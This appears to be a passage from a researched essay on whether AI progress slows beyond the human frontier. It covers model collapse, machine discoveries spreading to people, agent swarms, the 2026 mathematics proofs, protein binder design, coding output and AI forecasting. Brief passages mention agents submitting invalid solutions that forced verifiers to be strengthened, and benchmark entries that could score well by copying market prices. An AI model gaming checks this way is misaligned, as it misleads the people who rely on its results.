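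Chance alone can cause such losses. Suppose 5 out of 5,000 human-written texts mention a rare disease. A model learns from them and writes 5,000 new texts, mentioning the disease at the correct average rate of one in 1,000. Each later model learns only from the texts written by the one before it. By chance, some models will mention the disease fewer than five times and others more, but once a model's texts don't mention it at all, later models cannot learn about it.

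| Generations of models | Chance that the disease has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 63% |

Low-temperature sampling would make this much worse. If the model chose between mentioning the disease and leaving it out, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the rate of mentions from one in 1,000 to about one in a million in a single generation.

In terms of cultural evolution, this is a failure of transmission fidelity. The obvious remedy is to train every model on the 5,000 human texts as well, so that its training data will always include all five mentions. Larger samples also help. With 50,000 texts and 50 mentions in each generation, the chance of losing the disease within ten generations is about 0.02%.

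Checking the output prevents a different kind of loss, in which mistakes build up and crowd out the truth. AlphaProof could learn from its own proofs because a proof checker had tested them. But a checker can't restore a rare fact that has disappeared, so developers need both old records and checks. Training on some model output doesn't have to cause collapse, since OpenAI's models became better at prediction in 2026 while learning partly from earlier models' text.

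### People and machines as one population

People and machines also learn from each other, so a discovery by either can enter a shared culture. Go players, for example, learned from machines after AlphaGo. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people would preserve a machine's discovery after the machine was no longer present.

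Researchers asked 1,155 people to earn points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. During a five-minute practice period, people practised on six networks and the machines on 1,000. Players in later generations could see the scores of five members of the previous generation and choose one to learn from.

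Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines, and in 9 of those populations people still used it in the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of people in the later generations of mixed populations could also describe the strategy in words, which shows that they were not just repeating moves.

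The other six populations lost the strategy, although it was simple and earned more points. Human groups lose skills in the same way, through imperfect copying. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last among people only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works. They note that AlphaFold can predict protein shapes but has not given people any new intuition for predicting them.

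AI can also reduce the variety that human culture depends on. Zhong and colleagues added AI to Henrich's model by assuming that it makes copying more accurate but learners' results more alike. People who use AI as a complement ask it for advice and do most of the work themselves. In the main example, this reduces copying error (α) by 20% and the spread of results (β) by 5%. People who use it as a substitute let it do most of the work, which halves both.

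The table applies Henrich's equation to 1,000 learners who all use AI in the same way. It assumes the skill has an α of 5β before anyone uses AI. Scores are in units of the original β.

| Use of AI | Average learner's score relative to the person copied | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Learners who use AI as a substitute get closest to the person they copy, so they look the most successful. But because their results are similar, few surpass that person, and the group's skill grows half as fast as it would without AI. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, populations using AI as a substitute did better at first, but those using it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. Substitution still spreads when people imitate whoever is doing better, much as copying spreads in Rogers'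 paradox. Groups whose members learn mostly from each other can resist substitution, because a group that keeps its variety eventually does better than its neighbours.

The percentages are assumptions, and with other values AI might do little harm. The model also leaves out any discoveries AI makes itself. If AI adds good new ideas faster than it makes people's ideas more alike, as the machines did in the network experiment, human culture could still speed up.

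### Have AI agents shown a ratchet?

Researchers who study culture call it a "ratchet" when a population keeps its gains and builds on them over many rounds. Bianchi and colleagues looked for a ratchet on EinsteinArena, a public website where different people's agents work on open mathematical problems. Agents can see and discuss the best solutions and test their own with an automatic verifier. The site opened in March 2026, and by May agents had set records on 11 problems.

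One problem is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The record had stood at 582 for about 40 years before it rose to 592 and then 593. One agent found an arrangement of 594 balls with a small overlap, and several others improved it only slightly. Another agent then found a much better arrangement. An agent called KawaiiCorgi started from that arrangement and almost eliminated the remaining overlap. It noticed that many of the resulting numbers were very close to integers and rounded them, which gave a valid solution. The researchers then had agents extend this work, and the record reached 604.

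This looks very much like cumulative culture, but EinsteinArena had no comparison group of agents working alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) included one in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhancement of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*. They gave copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the theoretical physics problem of enlarging the energy gap of certain fragile electron states. A larger gap makes these states more robust and could let them survive at higher temperatures. Up to 48 agents shared ideas on a message board, with no leader or assigned roles, and a program checked each proposal.

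| Starting point | Increase in the gap by the best group | Increase by six agents working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10.8 times | 1.1 to 3.2 times |
| Model 2 | 16.3 times | 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 times; the other three found nothing valid |

In a group of 18 agents working on model 1, one agent increased the gap by a factor of 1.3. A second raised the factor to 2.4, using a rule that several others had helped work out. A third combined partial results from six agents and reached 2.9, then 8.1 and finally 10.56.

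A group can look better just because it has more members. According to *s³* (2026), the advantage of agent groups can shrink or disappear when the same number of agents work alone with equal budgets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that each agent in a group used less computing than an agent working alone, but the groups had many more agents, so the six agents working alone are not an equal comparison. Luck might explain a good part of the difference on model 2, but it is a less likely explanation on model 1, where the best agent working alone achieved less than a third of the group's gain.

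The group's advantage seems to have come from combining ideas. In the first two hours, its 18 agents tried 38 search strategies. Two agents working alone tried 6, which was more per agent than the group tried. But large gains required changing two kinds of setting together. The group did this in 45% of its proposals, compared with less than 1% for the lone agents, because different agents in the group had found the useful settings of each kind. So even copies of a single model can divide up a search and build on one another's results.

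Too much sharing can end that variety. When agents in *SwarmResearch* (2026) could all see a stronger solution, they dropped their own lines of work to improve it, as people did in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups. The system therefore limits what each agent sees.

A ratchet also has to keep earlier gains. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) examined systems that repeatedly revise the software around a language model without changing its weights. The systems learned to solve new tasks but stopped solving some old ones, and their average scores could hide the losses. Perfect copies of old files don't prevent these losses if the system replaces a version that was better at some tasks.

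On single problems with automatic checks, AI agents have kept and extended one another's gains through several steps, sometimes passing the best previous result. Nobody has yet shown a population of agents doing this for many rounds across a wide range of problems without people choosing the problems and maintaining the checks. On EinsteinArena, the researchers often had to strengthen the verifiers to keep out invalid solutions. Where no verifier exists, agents can produce work faster than anyone can check it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that wrote research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five fields within weeks, and identifies review as the scarce resource.

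## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of the slowdown prediction

Mathematics is the cleanest available test of whether AI slows down at the human frontier. Reviewing AI's research is slow in most fields, but in mathematics a computer can do much of the reviewing. The frontier is also unusually easy to find, because mathematicians publish the problems they can't solve. If a model proves an open conjecture, it can't simply have copied the proof from its training text.

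Mathematics also differs from other fields in that human mistakes in the answer key can't make a model's score level off, and nobody has to wait for real-world measurements. These advantages make it one of the most favourable subjects for AI, so slow progress there would have been strong evidence for the slowdown prediction, but fast progress doesn't mean that medicine will follow.

The models that produced the 2026 results were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so their record tests the culture overhang argument but not Cotton-Barratt's argument about pure imitation.

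Famous problems are better evidence than obscure ones, which may be open only because hardly anyone has tried them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes one insider's joke that when AI solves a problem in the insider's field, it has merely beaten "dan", the only person who seriously tried it in the last decade.

### The results from May to November

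| Date in 2026 | Result | How long the question had been open |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | 80 years |
| Summer | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | 87 years |
| Early August | Ten results, including the first non-sofic group | 27 years for the non-sofic group |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | At least 26 years |
| 6 October | Results on 372 problems, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Varies |
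| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 167 years |
| 23 November | Proof of VP ≠ VNP | Nearly 50 years |

The August results came from Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. One result was a mathematical group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a particular way. Another was the first improvement since 1978 to the general upper limit on how densely balls can fill a space of many dimensions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

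OpenAI's Noam Brown said at the time that the company had also tried other major problems without success. It had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September one of its models solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases move. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) puts the computing cost at millions of dollars.

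The October release was much cheaper per result. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the breakdown below, in which the categories overlap.

| Kind of result | Share of the 372 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fully solved | 63% | 234 |
| Special cases solved | 27% | 100 |
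| Complete proof in Lean | 42% | 156 |
| Counterexample | 21% | 78 |

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

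The most important October result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both hypotheses concern the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that these real parts all equal 1/2. The October proof showed that none is greater than 7/8.

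This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis reduces it to roughly √x. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows an error of about 10²¹, or one prime in 18, compared with about 10¹², or one prime in 18 billion, under the full hypothesis.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

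1. The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independently written proof checkers accept the proof.

The first and third checks were necessary because software can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves the intended statement. The proof passed all four checks, so the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem.

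Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows of a 2 × 2 table are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 30 × 30 table, each is a sum of more than 10³² products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about 20,000 operations. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

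AI's progress on this problem took less than four months. In August OpenAI's model proved that a formula for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least about n⁴/log n operations. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an October result showing that expressing the permanent as a determinant requires a determinant of size at least order n³. The November theorem gives a lower limit that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

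### Did progress slow down past the frontier?

By May 2026 at the latest, AI had passed the human frontier on at least one well-known problem. If progress had then slowed to roughly human speed, we would have seen a few more such results by December. Instead there were hundreds, including solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the first 26 years of the Millennium Prize Problems, people solved one of the seven without AI. In 2026, AI solved one and helped to solve another, and two in a year is more than 50 times the earlier rate. Three solved problems are a very small sample, but the difference is hard to attribute to luck.

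A more literal form of the prediction, that AI will advance more slowly after reaching the frontier than it did before, is harder to test. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, AI systems struggled with simple grade-school word problems. If school and university courses follow roughly historical order, as Mesoudi found, then AI covered well over 2,000 years of mathematical history in those five years, or more than 400 years per year.

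Alexander Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, predicted in August that mathematics would make 50 years of progress in the next two. If he is right, AI will have slowed by a factor of at least 16 but will still be advancing mathematics 25 times as fast as before. This calculation is crude, because mathematicians produced far more in the last century than in any earlier one, so measuring progress in calendar years exaggerates AI's early pace. Still, the slowdown prediction could be literally true without the stall that many people associate with it.

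Supporters of the culture overhang argument could reply that they always expected some easy discoveries just beyond the frontier. The August results partly fit that expectation. Within a day of hearing which problems Astra had solved, Alpöge used Anthropic's existing model Fable to solve five of the ten, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable already had the ability before anyone asked it the right questions, which Mowshowitz calls "a mathematical proofs overhang". OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems in October, which also fits if those were the easier ones. On this view, results will become rarer once companies have tried all the well-known problems.

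The Riemann hypothesis is the main difficulty for this reply, because leading mathematicians had worked on it for generations and few would have called it an easy discovery just beyond the frontier. The prediction can't be tested if every problem is counted as easy once AI has solved it.

Higher spending explains some of the speed. Brown said that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem in August, and the company then spent millions on Navier–Stokes. More spending can produce more results without any improvement in the models, so a count of solved problems overstates how fast the models improved. The results are still real, and companies can keep spending as long as they think the results are worth the money.

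In mathematics, the expectation that AI would slow to roughly human speed at the frontier was wrong, at least for the first half year. That is a short time, and a long stretch without discoveries in 2027 would be evidence that the easy-discoveries explanation was partly right.

### New combinations of old ideas

Even very fast progress could have a limit if models only rearrange what people already know. The quasi-Riemann proof is the best-documented case of a model combining known ideas. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but the model found hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the model used, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

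Leech and colleagues also rate the proof's originality as low. It includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. They still rate its significance as unprecedented, so a proof that mostly combines existing methods can be extremely important. Maksym Radziwiłł, who also developed some of the techniques, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker form.

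Several of the August results also combined earlier work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces the key step in the non-sofic group construction to papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. OpenAI said it would make small updates to its paper. Miller's complaint is about credit, but it also shows how much the model had taken from recent human work.

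The computer scientist Henry Yuen recognised his own work in another August proof. He had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016. Astra's argument started where his paper stopped and added techniques that he thought specialists in two other areas probably knew between them. Cunningham's radiologists and Abreu and colleagues' fictional experts also had complementary knowledge of this kind, but here the result was a theorem that nobody had proved before.

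*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 12 August 2026) emphasized counterexamples rather than recombination. Gowers observed that almost all the most famous problems language models had solved were settled by a counterexample, a single object that lacks a property claimed for every object of its kind. He added that models could also prove difficult statements, and that it isn't always obvious what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes technically refutes the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are not such sums. But nobody would call it a counterexample, because the hard part is proving something about all large odd numbers.

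Gowers expected his analysis to become outdated quickly, and it did. Only 21% of OpenAI's results in October were counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are general statements that needed proofs. Gowers had also argued that if models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would produce a much bigger flood of results. Eight weeks later OpenAI released 722 papers. But it published nothing on about nine in ten of the problems it had tried, so this output did not show that models were better than humans at every aspect of mathematics.

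### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

A person played a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis than in most of the October results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, used multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Alpöge compares looking for one to trying to differentiate a whole number.

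In a simpler problem, Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas, one of which he describes as already new and shocking. He guided the work to the corresponding situation for prime numbers, where he and Claude considered linking many theta lifts, which are constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link would imitate multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of √X links for a sum over prime powers up to X. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

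By this account, Alpöge supplied the direction and Claude supplied many of the decisive steps. The account is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude. We can't tell from it whether Claude would have found the direction alone, but it does suggest that the proof contains some new ideas as well as old ones. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new branch of mathematics in it. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas, and a new connection seems to have been enough.

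### Whether recombination is a limit

People also make most of their discoveries by combining and changing ideas they already have. Einstein did so, and nobody concludes from this that he had reached the limit of human culture.

Every new theorem or technique in mathematics adds to the supply that can be recombined, so recombination is not limited the way it would be if that supply were fixed. Adding one technique to a stock of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs and nearly half a million new groups of three. Most of these combinations will be useless, but their number grows much faster than the number of techniques.

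Later results already build on AI's results. Four other papers in the October release cite the quasi-Riemann proof, and the paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other results from the release. Mathematicians have written at least five papers that build on the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. This is cumulative culture, because a discovery by one company's model helped a person and another company's model make a larger discovery.

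Steven Byrnes could still say that none of this required a model to build new concepts on top of other new concepts. The quasi-Riemann proof seems to support him, since it used old concepts and experts followed it fairly quickly. The Riemann proof is harder to classify because people don't yet understand it well enough. But if models can prove the Riemann hypothesis without meeting his standard, then the standard describes one way of making progress that isn't necessary for passing the human frontier.

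A more serious possible limit is that people had posed all these problems. Mathematicians took generations to learn which questions were worth asking, and the list of 4,000 problems was as much a part of the culture overhang as any textbook. Progress might slow if AI used up the good questions and couldn't think of new ones. The 2026 results don't test this, because OpenAI and Alpöge chose problems that were already famous or at least well defined.

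### Can people keep up?

Supporters of the culture overhang argument also predicted, more tentatively, that people would find it unexpectedly easy to keep up with AI. Their best example is the 199-page quasi-Riemann proof, which OpenAI released on 6 October. According to Quanta Magazine, human experts had worked through it by 19 October and were starting to consider what it could mean. They had an advantage, because Dunn, Radziwiłł and their colleagues had invented some of its techniques.

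Yuen found the proof of his favourite problem harder to absorb. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon without learning why anyone would have tried the approach. OpenAI had published a summary of the model's reasoning, but at the crucial point the summary contained what Yuen called a leap of intuition.

The Riemann proof was much harder to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary language runs to about 60,000 pages. At ten pages a day, reading it would take more than 16 years. Alpöge had first given the length as more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

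But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, confirmed with several checkers that it proves the same theorems. His paper, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also provides a 265-page guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide is incomplete because it reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove, but the Lean version is complete.

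On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (*Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Plus Maths). Mathematicians are clearly making progress, but they have not kept up easily, since the proof still lacks a complete readable account after two weeks of intense work by specialists and AI.

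Some philosophers think this affects whether it is a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible, that mathematicians should be able to share it, and that it should give them understanding. On their view, a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it without trusting anyone else.

The Lean proof is fairly trustworthy. Anyone with enough computing power can run Rubinstein's published scripts, and they have to trust the checking software but not Alpöge or Claude. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Their point about understanding is stronger, because someone who runs the scripts learns that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why. This gap in understanding doesn't support the prediction that AI would slow down, since mathematicians can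 already use the theorem to prove other things. It does count against the prediction that people would keep up, because mathematicians want to know more than which statements are true.

The number of proofs may become a bigger obstacle than their length. If each of the 722 October papers took three specialists two weeks to understand, the total would be about 83 person-years of work. The model's successful attempts used computing equivalent to about 47 days of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The world's mathematicians could understand one such release, but only a few people have the background for any given paper, and they would have to keep setting aside their own research as more releases arrived.

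Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for explaining results and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". AI can help with this, as it did when it shortened the Riemann proof. Elliot Glazer, who debated the August results, thinks that important mathematics will always contain ideas that people can understand. The mathematician Daniel Litt agrees, but fears that mathematicians could rely on AI for theorems and stop training the next generation, which would leave nobody able to understand those ideas.

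## Progress where answers are slow or costly to check

A computer can usually check a proof in Lean within hours, but a company may wait ten years to learn whether its new drug helps patients. If AI passed the human frontier in mathematics only because proofs are easy to check, it might stay near human level in medicine, business and government.

### How long one check takes

The table ranks questions by how long it takes to check an answer. Its figures for proteins come from two laboratory companies. Twist Bioscience reports in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* that it tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks. Adaptyv estimates that a small project takes a few weeks from first idea to laboratory results and costs a couple of thousand dollars. Most of the other entries are rough estimates.

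| Question | Time for one check | Cost | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this code pass its tests? | Seconds to minutes | Cents | Faults the tests don't cover |
| Is this Lean proof valid? | Seconds to hours | Cents to dollars | Whether the theorem matters |
| Does this new protein stick to its target? | Two or three weeks | Up to a couple of thousand dollars for a small batch | Whether it does anything useful in the body |
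| Was this forecast for the coming year good? | Days to a year | Very little | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
| Is this drug safe and effective? | About ten years | Up to billions of dollars | Rare or late side effects |
| Was this business strategy right? | Years | Much of a company's money | What another strategy would have achieved |
| Was this national policy or 30-year forecast right? | Decades | Nobody can run it again | What would have happened otherwise |

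Most fields have several checks of increasing difficulty. Adaptyv lists questions that remain after a protein is shown to stick to its target, such as whether a factory can make it reliably, whether it has the intended effect in living cells and whether it is safe in a patient. AI could do better than people on an early check and still have no results on a later one.

Slow checks limit how often a designer can learn from results more than how many designs can be tested. A laboratory can test a thousand proteins at once, but if each round takes three weeks, the designer can learn from the results only about 17 times a year. In Go, where a computer can score each game immediately, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days.

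### Designing proteins that bind

Many drugs and diagnostic tests rely on binders, proteins that stick to one chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports evidence that proteins based on its models' designs bound all five targets in a laboratory test. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, explains that a specialised model then chose the amino acids, the building blocks of the protein, and two others screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs that reached the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

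If each design independently had a 10.9% chance of working, the chance of at least one success among 20 would be 1 − 0.891²⁰, or about 90%. On average, about two of the 20 would work, and laboratory tests would identify them, much as a proof checker identifies a rare correct proof.

But the results were not independent, because some targets were much harder than others. The table assumes that OpenAI tested about 64 designs per target.

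| Target | Designs that bound | Estimated success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | 99.9% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 93% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 80% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 61% |
| TrkA | 1 | 1.6% | 27% |

The average chance of success is 72% rather than 90%. For a target like TrkA, a researcher would need to test about 147 designs for a 90% chance, which is still few enough for one round.

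These results don't put GPT-6.2 past the frontier. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares its 10.9% success rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, although success rates on different targets are hard to compare. GPT-6.2 did better when it started from proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding parts of existing antibody fragments, about two thirds of the new versions still bound.

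Claude got further by using the specialised models as tools. In Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, two Claude models received the names of 16 targets, a computing budget and a 16,000-word guide to running a design project. They chose where on each target to bind, installed the design software and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound to their target. Among the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% bound.

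Several of the targets had already appeared in open competitions, so Claude's designs can be compared with people's. For the protein RBX1, 9 of 245 competition designs had bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best design bound about 12 times as tightly as the winning entry when a laboratory measured both together. Adaptyv, which ran the competitions, says that Claude's best binders beat the winners in five of six competitions, but not in the one for the Nipah virus.

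Claude had an advantage over the competitors because its reading list included reports on those competitions and their results. It screened out designs that resembled published ones, but it could still learn which approaches had worked. The results are good evidence that AI can outperform most human designers at this task, but weaker evidence that it can outperform the best of them if they had the same reading and tools.

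Claude did all this without laboratory feedback during the work. It relied on programs that predict whether two proteins will bind, a fast but imperfect substitute for the real test. So AI can do very well in a field where the real check takes weeks, but this example doesn't show that it can do so without a quick check.

### More code, but few more releases

Tests can check software quickly, but people still have to decide whether a program is worth releasing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

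| What they counted | Amount relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra human work. If code (C) and human work (H) both start at 1 and matter equally, a stage's output is

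[(C⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would add almost nothing more unless people also did more work. The gain shrinks again at the next stage.

The study doesn't show that AI is no better than people at programming. It measured what developers released while using AI, and a developer with an excellent assistant may still release only one app a year because that is the only one customers want. Commits can also be trivial, so 180% more commits may not mean 180% more useful work. The data cover tools available between 2022 and early 2026, so they exclude the latest models.

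Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The researchers couldn't tell whether many of the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them, because they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. People have limited time for apps, so total use would be a poor measure of AI's ability even if every new app were excellent.

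### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI can answer the same questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on the institute's benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time.

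The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used statistics to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are competing against people who "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

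Another problem, which Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, is that an entrant could score very well on ForecastBench just by copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price for each market question, and that price already pools many people's judgements. By August, 442 of the entrants with enough results had done worse than the price they were shown, and none had reliably beaten it.

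The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament in which professionals and AI systems (bots) compete at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals, where zero would be a draw.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
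| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to be significant, so the teams were about equal. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bots had roughly reached Cunningham's medium standard, a crowd's pooled answer, but not the strong standard, the best single person.

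This roughly fits the slowdown prediction, with rapid improvement up to the level of expert groups and little change since. But two seasons are too few to establish a plateau. Some events are also unpredictable for anyone, which limits how far even a perfect forecaster could outperform expert groups.

Luck makes small improvements in forecasting hard to detect, whereas a proof checker can give a definite answer from a single proof. Suppose some events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first has an average squared error of 0.21 and the second 0.22, but the second has a 30% chance of scoring better on any one question. The first forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its typical random error only after about 340 independent questions.

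AI does better on ForecastBench's other questions, which ask about regularly updated data such as share prices. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions by July. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says AI has its largest advantage here because of long records and quick feedback. That supports the idea that quick, easy checking matters, but looking up a lot of data also helps on these questions, and computers do that well anyway.

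### Writing for readers

The evidence on writing is less direct. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. As with apps, this shows what happened when publishing became easier, but it is weak evidence of how good AI's best work can be. If 200 books with an average rating of 3 out of 10 are added to 100 with an average of 6, the overall average falls to 4, yet some of the new books could be better than anything published before.

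### Standing in for a verifier

When a real check takes too long, developers can have people rate a model's answers, train another model to grade them, or build a simulation. Each of these methods can pass human limits on to the model.

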